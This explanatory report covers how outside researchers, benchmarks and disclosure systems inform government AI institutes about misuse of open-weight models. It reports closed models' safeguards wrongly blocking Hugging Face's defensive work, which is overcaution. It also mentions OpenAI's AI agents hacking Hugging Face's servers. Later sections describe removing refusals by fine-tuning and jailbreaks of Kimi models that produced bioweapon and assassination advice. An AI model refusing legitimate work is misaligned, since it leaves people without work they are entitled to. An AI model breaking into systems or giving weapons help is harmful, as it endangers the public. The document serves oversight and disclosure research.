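# How independent research informs government AI safety institutes about misuse of open-weight models

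## Open-weight models, the government institutes and outside researchers

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models and advise on their dangers. Much of what these institutes know about open-weight models comes from universities, nonprofits and security firms that are independent of the models' developers.

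Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with a model's help. Someone might use a model to break into a company's network, get further with a chemical weapon than they could alone, run a fraud or produce abusive imagery. Misuse risk is the likelihood and size of such harm. The institutes also study a separate subject, models that malfunction or act against their operators' wishes.

### What publishing the weights changes

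Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns a request into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes the ways a company can share a model. Some models are available only through one app. Others accept requests from customers' own software, and a few companies also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) while the weights stay on the company's servers. These are all closed-weight models. With an open-weight model, the company puts the weights online. People often call such models "open source", but that term usually implies that the training code is also available and that the licence has few conditions. Meta's Llama models have restrictive terms and come without training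 code, so they are open-weight but not open source.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, and only some of them remain when a developer publishes the model's weights. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious accounts and user bans are part of the service that hosts the model, so they don't apply when someone runs the model on their own machine. If the developer releases a filter with the weights, the user can delete it.

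Users can undo even a model's refusals with further training, and many don't need to do that work themselves. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the usual label for versions that no longer refuse, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the broadcaster that safeguards on open weights are "effectively meaningless". That slightly overstates the problem, because many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The ready-made versions do make skill less necessary. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which removes knowledge as well as willingness to help.

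Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model. Hosting sites can remove an open-weight model, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines keep working, and fixes reach only the people who install them. The developer also can no longer see what users do with the model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, which it could do in part because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

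The same freedom is the reason to publish the weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let a university or a small firm start from a trained model. They can adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, or to legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patients' data on site. Open models also tend to be cheaper to use. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings and look for flaws that the developer missed, though Bengio and colleagues caution that having more testers does not guarantee that anyone finds them.

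People who defend computer systems also have reasons to want open-weight models. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use a model to analyze the attack. CBS News reported that the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Google publishes some open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both companies have a commercial interest in the debate.

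Whether the benefits outweigh the added risk depends on the model. They may well do so if the model is too weak to be dangerous. Someone therefore has to find out what each new model can do, and governments have given much of that job to the institutes.

### What the institutes can demand and what they can only ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has over 100 technical staff.

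AISI has no power to compel developers. Companies let it test closed models before release under voluntary agreements, but this arrangement faltered in September 2026. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over, and AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

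The law does not look likely to change soon. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government's legislative programme for the year contained no AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When ministers announced new AI security plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

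AISI's American counterpart has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) confirmed. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump had told federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI remains the most convenient short name for all three.

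The mission changed with the first renaming. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the original institute's job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and convene a consortium on responsible development. The current list of duties, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, puts national security first. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of what AI systems can do in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of "adversaries", looks for back doors in them, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that Washington considers burdensome. The change matters less for open-weight misuse than the loss of the word "safety" suggests, because hacking and weapons stayed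 on the list and the attention to adversaries brings in the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights.

CAISI also cannot compel developers to cooperate. NIST may issue guidelines but cannot make them binding, as Just Security notes. In mid-2026 no statute set out CAISI's duties, and nobody in the federal government or the AI companies was legally obliged to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI relies instead on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide.

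CAISI is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer, which also counted part of a government loan, put CAISI's funding at $15 million for 2026 and AISI's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, amid a dispute over political control.

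The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the Act's *Article 92* (European Commission), the Office may test a model when the company has not provided enough information to establish compliance, or to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to require source code, weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

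The Office can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to talk first and uses these powers only if talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

Outside researchers have a formal place in the European system. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and an alert from the panel can set off an evaluation. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

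A developer cannot avoid the strictest European rules by publishing its model's weights. Free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presumes that a model is highly capable, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies outside the EU count as providers if they make a model available there, including for download, so the law also applies to Chinese developers.

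It is much less effective for downloaded copies. A recall can remove a model from official sites but leave private copies in place. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US also cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network works by agreement and has no power over companies. In 2026 it completed its first guidance document, written for evaluators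 outside government. The AI Security Institute summarised the guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers the choice of benchmarks, the comparability of results, and elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do.

### Why outsiders matter more for open weights

An institute that has a voluntary agreement with a developer can learn things about a closed model that nobody else outside the company can. It may receive a version without safeguards before release. Publishing the weights removes most of that advantage, because outside researchers and institutes can then test the model without the developer's permission. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute planned to run its standard hacking tests on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as soon as the weights were public.

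Hardware is the harder constraint. In February 2026, NIST sought companies that could quickly host newly released open-weight models for CAISI without retaining the data, as Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. If a federal agency needs outside help to run the largest models, a university group will find it even harder to get the hardware.

Anthropic can search its own records for people working on weapons, but no company holds such records for a model running on a private computer. Evidence of real misuse therefore also comes from outside the developer, from whoever investigates the crime or attack.

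For its 2026 tests, AISI chose two likely leaders in hacking ability among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of them Chinese. Publishing the weights may suit companies that are short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity, and how open weights let other firms run the model.

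Chinese developers have fewer ties to the Western institutes. None of the companies in CAISI's May announcement is Chinese, and China does not belong to the international network. Informal contact can also fail. The security firm Mindgard got past the safeguards of an earlier Kimi model and alerted Moonshot, but told CBS News that it had heard nothing back. That single case is weak evidence about the whole industry. Still, the institutes cannot count on getting early access to these models or the developers' own test results, so they work largely from the same public files as everyone else.

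Kimi K3 is also an example of how an academic test can lead to an official finding. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, before the model's weights were released, AISI and CAISI jointly ran the benchmark on Kimi K3, added a simulated attack on a company network, and compared the results with those of other models. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a selection of tests, so CAISI (2026) published the assessment as preliminary. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed confirmed in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone could then repeat the test, remove the model's refusals and test again, or watch for its use in real attacks. Governments had to judge how much danger the release had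 added and decide what to do about it.

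## Consultations, expert reviews, grants and research agreements

ExploitBench was already public, so AISI and CAISI could run it on Kimi K3 without inviting its developers to contribute. Governments also seek outside evidence by inviting written comments, recruiting academics to review the research, paying for studies and signing agreements to build tests jointly.

### The 2024 consultation on open weights

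In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which told the Commerce Secretary to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights and report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, did this work. It published its questions on 26 February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. "Dual-use" here means useful for ordinary work and also good at something dangerous, such as hacking.

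Anyone could reply to the consultation, and NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Commenters included Meta, Google, university researchers, civil-liberties groups and the government's own cybersecurity agency. A comment is a written argument with references, so for researchers the consultation was mainly a way to put published work in front of officials. NTIA decided what to use and cited it in the endnotes of its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

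The most influential contribution was probably the proposal to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues urged NTIA to do this, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues had set out a method for it in a 2024 paper. NTIA adopted the approach and cited more than a dozen comments in favour of it, several of them from companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, Databricks and GitHub. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and biological threats, also supported it.

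This framing made restrictions harder to justify because it required evidence that an open model gave more help than a closed model or a web search, not just that it could give dangerous answers. NTIA found this difficult to assess with the research available in 2024.

On weapons, NTIA cited a red-team study (an exercise in which people play the attacker) by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. It used the study to support the point that nobody yet knew how much more an open model could tell a would-be weapon-maker than other sources could. It then wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered any help on these tasks beyond what was on the internet. The evidence did not support so strong a claim. NTIA itself gave AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shape of proteins, as a counterpoint in an endnote, and conceded elsewhere that earlier tests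 might not have covered all the available models.

Other outside work was more worrying. Pranav Gade and colleagues had shown that removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200 and left the model as capable as before. The security firm CrowdStrike had linked Llama 2 to the theft of employees' login details. The Johns Hopkins centre noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model for designing DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. Other people can therefore restore a dangerous ability that a developer has left out of an open model.

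NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised watching for risks without restricting the open models that already exist. It also had a practical reason for this advice, which was that a ban would have cut off much of the research that might settle the question.

Monitoring helps only if there is time to react. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it, and the commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted about eight months between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model that rivalled it, compared with 28 months for an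 earlier pair. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA gave the length only as "months or years" and advised the government to measure the gap itself.

NTIA drew up a grid for weapons as an example of how monitoring might lead to a decision. One axis is the training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate to none. The other is where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If it took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If a master's degree were enough and no law restricted the materials, the government should consider restricting either the weights or the materials. To fill in such a grid, officials would need researchers to estimate what people with different levels of training could do with a model, which they could not learn from a benchmark score alone.

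NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they might find proof of danger only after the weights were public. The executive order's definition also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (another word for weights), although people were already producing child abuse imagery with much smaller ones. The government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

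President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and NTIA's advice was never binding. Some of the monitoring happens anyway. For example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

The same executive order required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers. In July 2024 the US institute published the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidelines on managing misuse risk, and asked for comments. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

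Some commenters thought the draft did not account enough for differences between models. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, asked in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for advice suited to open as well as closed models. It also wanted a system for reporting misuse after release, and asked AISI to consider how misuse could spread through networks of AI agents. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. It wanted NIST to recognise how limited the measurement of misuse risk still was, and to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance for it existed.

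NIST released a second draft on 15 January 2025. It added material to help developers of open models apply the practices in proportion to their circumstances, and it put more weight on marginal risk throughout. It also added advice for organisations other than the developer, and appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyberattacks. NIST's list of the main changes does not mention networks of agents.

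It is hard to tell how much any one commenter achieved. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), also recognised some of its earlier suggestions in the new draft. Both groups had an interest in presenting their comments as effective. NIST confirmed in its official notice that it had made changes in response to the first round of comments, but credited the commenters as a group.

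The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out specific tasks for people outside the developer. Independent evaluators can help define standards for audits and find ways to bring evidence of real harm into risk assessments. Academics can develop safeguards and better tools for measuring misuse risk. NIST suggests that sites hosting models monitor and report signs of misuse, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do alone.

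NIST also acknowledged that the available methods were weak. An inexpensive early benchmark may suggest a danger that does not appear under more realistic conditions. Testers often lack an attacker's time, resources or specialist expertise, and simulating an attack realistically may be dangerous or unethical. Knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is scarce and closely guarded, so a developer may have no one who can judge the results.

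Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have finished the document. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper about measuring weapons risk, still cites the second public draft. NIST has published two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluations and AI 800-4 on monitoring AI systems after release. The commenters improved a text that researchers use and cite, but it is still a draft after almost two years, and following even a final version would be voluntary.

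### The International AI Safety Report

A consultation collects views from anyone who responds, while the *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of the published evidence by a chosen group of researchers. World leaders commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. More than 30 people write it, most of them from universities and nonprofits.

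Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to three groups of reviewers: the advisory panel, nominated by governments (including China's) and international organisations; senior researchers; and representatives of civil society and industry. For the 2026 edition, the third group included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can correct the science through their nominees but cannot dictate the wording. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

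AISI runs the project. It provides nine of the 14 people in the secretariat, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, provides the rest. AISI staff are therefore in regular contact with the researchers who produced much of the relevant work, though the staff do not write the conclusions.

Several members of the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had already influenced the American consultation, including Bommasani, Kapoor and Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos. NTIA repeatedly cited Seger's paper on the risks and benefits of publishing weights. They are obvious people to ask, but because they influenced both NTIA and the report, agreement between the two about open weights is weaker confirmation than it looks.

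The 2026 edition has a chapter on the benefits of open-weight models and the loss of control that comes with release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had given more detail on the risks in the report's second interim update, from November 2025. They estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap had shrunk. They also reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that methods for making open models resist tampering were still immature. Filtering dangerous topics out of the training data looked more robust than trying to make a finished model forget them. AISI has studied this kind of filtering with the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford.

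The weakness of such a review is that it is slow. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. At that pace, an annual assessment of any particular model quickly goes out of date. The interim updates help, but the writers can only summarise research that others have already done. They also cannot wait for certainty. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

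Bengio was also on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in May. They made the safety of open-weight models one of their priorities. Among other things, they want models tested before release to see what they could do if someone deliberately retrained them for harm. The Consensus lists research worth doing, so it is more useful to an institute deciding what to fund than to one assessing a model.

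### Grants and jobs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can fund new research. In March 2025 it opened the Challenge Fund, which gives each project between £50,000 and £200,000. According to its *Grants* page, researchers at universities and nonprofits in Britain or abroad may apply. The page does not list companies as eligible, which leaves out the security firms that find many of the flaws in AI models.

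Applicants begin with a short outline. If AISI shortlists them, one of its researchers works with them on the full proposal, and AISI then decides whether to fund it. Proposals must be for research that would not happen without the grant. AISI may use the results to test models and advise government. It sometimes also provides computing power, which a university group that wants to run a very large open-weight model could value as much as the money.

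When an AISI researcher is involved in a project, someone inside the institute is more likely to understand and use the findings. The institute also gains influence over the research question before the work begins. A researcher who wants to test something AISI considers unimportant will have to find funding elsewhere.

Applying for an AISI grant can be slow. On its own page, AISI promises a shortlisting decision within two to four weeks and a funding decision within four weeks of the full application. The government's official listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, allows up to 12 weeks for each, so an applicant could wait about six months before starting the research. AISI also normally pays in arrears, monthly according to its own page and at the end of the project according to the listing. A small nonprofit may struggle to cover its costs in the meantime, though a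 large university can.

AISI invites work on misuse and on attempts to bypass safeguards, but has not reserved any of the fund for open weights. An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how society can withstand the failure or misuse of AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. These projects are indirectly relevant to open weights, because stronger defences elsewhere are among the few measures left once a dangerous model is on private computers.

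Other researchers bring their knowledge into government by taking jobs there. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, has also served as a research director at AISI. In 2024 the US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, as its head of AI safety. People in such posts can see confidential test results that commenters and grant-holders would not. But they give up some freedom to publish, and they no longer count as independent of the institute while they work on a model for it.

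### CAISI's agreements and the DualChem benchmark

CAISI works with outside partners through cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a partner do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but US law does not let it pay the partner. These agreements therefore suit organisations that can cover their own costs, which few university groups can do for long.

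NIST has announced one such agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets people analyse data without seeing it. Tools like this could let an evaluator test a model on secret questions without revealing them to the company that runs it.

The agreement with Scale AI has produced more so far. Scale is an American company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers and governments. It is an interested party because Meta, which publishes the Llama models, bought almost half of it in 2025. CAISI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025. Their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

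The idea for the partnership came from Scale's early contact with the institute. Scale asked which areas of national security mattered most, and the government chose chemistry. Scale then built a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecule design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. An honest chemist might ask the DualChem questions, but the answers could also help someone with bad intentions. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of synthesising a protein, where the same process can produce a useful or a harmful substance.

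Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often assessed the severity of a question's potential harm differently from the experts. They usually answered questions even when they identified them as dual-use. Scale had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but FedScoop reported that Scale found no such pattern.

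For open-weight models, the accuracy figures matter more than the figures on refusals, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can add chemistry knowledge it lacks. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as dual-use, so for much of this material there was no refusal to remove. FedScoop gave combined results for all the models, which do not show whether open-weight models did better or worse than closed ones.

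A score on the benchmark's 600 questions is only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a real person, because the benchmark tests models and not people. Sehwag said the team wanted to study uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. A novice using the best model would get a wrong answer about a third of the time and might not know which answers were wrong, but a few correct answers at the right moment could still be enough.

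Scale has kept the questions private. If they were online, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model might then score well from memory. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own for this reason. Questions are easier to keep private when a model has open weights, because an evaluator can run it on its own machines without sending them to the developer. However, the secrecy also prevents other researchers from inspecting the questions or checking the marking.

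Fenkell also said that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government chose, though a company that sells evaluations would be expected to say so. The first test took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership. As Fenkell described the arrangement, Scale supplies the measurements, and the government has to analyse them and decide on policy.

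## Reports that researchers send in on their own initiative

Consultations, grants and research agreements all begin with a request from government. Researchers also find dangerous flaws that no official asked them to look for, and must then decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. Software security has had an established way of making these decisions for decades. AI researchers are now trying to adopt it, but it suits closed models better than open-weight ones.

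### Coordinated disclosure in software

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company that makes the program, which then has a limited period, typically a few months, to release a fix to users. During this embargo the researchers don't discuss the flaw publicly, though they can warn other affected companies. Afterwards they publish the finding.

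Many flaws affect products from several companies, and one researcher may not be able to trace them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It receives reports, coordinates fixes with the affected companies and publishes an advisory when the fixes are ready. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that no company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

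They argue that AI companies have nothing comparable for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people accepted into a programme who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read such agreements as preventing researchers from telling governments what they found, which would also keep the evidence from the institutes. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other companies about the same flaw, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic.

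Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a jailbreak had made its model give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### What changes when the weights are public

Telling the developer first about a flaw in an open-weight model still makes sense, because the developer can fix the version on its own servers and train the next model differently. But it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. Other companies that host the model can add filters if someone tells them about the flaw.

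A jailbreak is also less important in an open-weight model, because a determined user can remove the refusals altogether. It is often more useful to report what the model can do, such as find a particular kind of security hole in company networks. Even if the developer cannot remove that ability, software companies can look for the same holes and close them, and an institute can run its own tests and warn ministers. They may therefore need the details as urgently as the developer does.

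The publication date is also harder to choose. With ordinary software, the embargo can end when most users have the fix. A fix may never reach most users of a downloaded model, so researchers have to judge how long defenders need to prepare, then publish while the flaw remains.

### The 2025 proposal

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 33 co-authors, proposed a system for disclosing flaws in AI. They came from universities, AI companies, nonprofits and firms that run "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting flaws). *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarised the plan, which has three main parts: a standard report, legal protection for researchers and a central body to pass reports on.

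The standard report identifies the system, records when the researcher tested it, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also lists the policies the flaw violates and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the researcher should add how often the bad answers appear, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and one alarming reply may be a fluke.

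The central body, which Longpre and Appel call a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including model developers, app makers, sites that host or distribute models, and government agencies. This is close to what open-weight models require, because the developer is only one of several recipients. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it while companies work on a remedy. Longpre and Appel do not give a rule for flaws that nobody can remedy.

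### FLARE-AI

Longpre and another group of colleagues later built part of this system. On 1 July 2026 they released FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and choose who receives the report.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. They found that the forms ranged from seven fields to 53 and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They saw little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the reporting channels existed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that reporting a flaw to a dozen companies whose models share it could take a day or more.

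FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Researchers can fill in up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. The site then turns the answers into a file that the recipients' software can read. Researchers can download this file and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

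If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site refuses the report and directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities. In many places, possessing such images is a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this, although it is a serious problem for anyone studying open-weight image generators.

Researchers using FLARE-AI can in principle choose from dozens of recipients, including AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, but at its launch it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its connections include CERT/CC's reporting system, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that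 build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, as they do for flaws in ordinary software.

The connections to government are weaker. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is on the list of possible recipients, and the 49 experts who advised on the design included one person from CISA but nobody from AISI or CAISI. FLARE-AI also does not format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office, though Longpre and colleagues note that some recipients have their own channels for forwarding reports to the authorities. An institute might therefore hear about a dangerous model second-hand, or only if the researcher thinks to write to it directly.

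Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures when they launched the site, and Longpre and colleagues left the question of whether it increases reporting to future research. They also deferred work on flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning. This is a large gap for open-weight models, because thousands of modified versions can inherit flaws from a single model.

### Mindgard and Moonshot

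The security firm Mindgard told CBS News that it had heard nothing back from Moonshot, but Moonshot eventually replied. The case is an example of how disclosure works without a coordinator.

In July 2026 Mindgard found it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Once jailbroken, the models gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said a jailbroken Kimi would also produce unprompted suggestions on other harmful subjects. The firm believed hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers connected to it and reach the internet from there, which would give them a base for attacks.

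Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. It described its findings in a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard said Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month, as bdnews24.com reported in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's report, Garraghan defended the decision to publish by saying that Mindgard had told the developer first and had left out essential details of the method. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was conducting an internal review and was in discussions with Mindgard. In an email asking Mindgard for more information, Moonshot wrote that its models had generally shown a "high refusal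 rate" for such requests in its own tests. Moonshot defended its safeguards in these statements but did not object to the publication.

Both companies may be right, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request for help with a weapon and still comply with a carefully constructed one. Moonshot's figure would be more informative if the company said whether its tests included jailbreaks.

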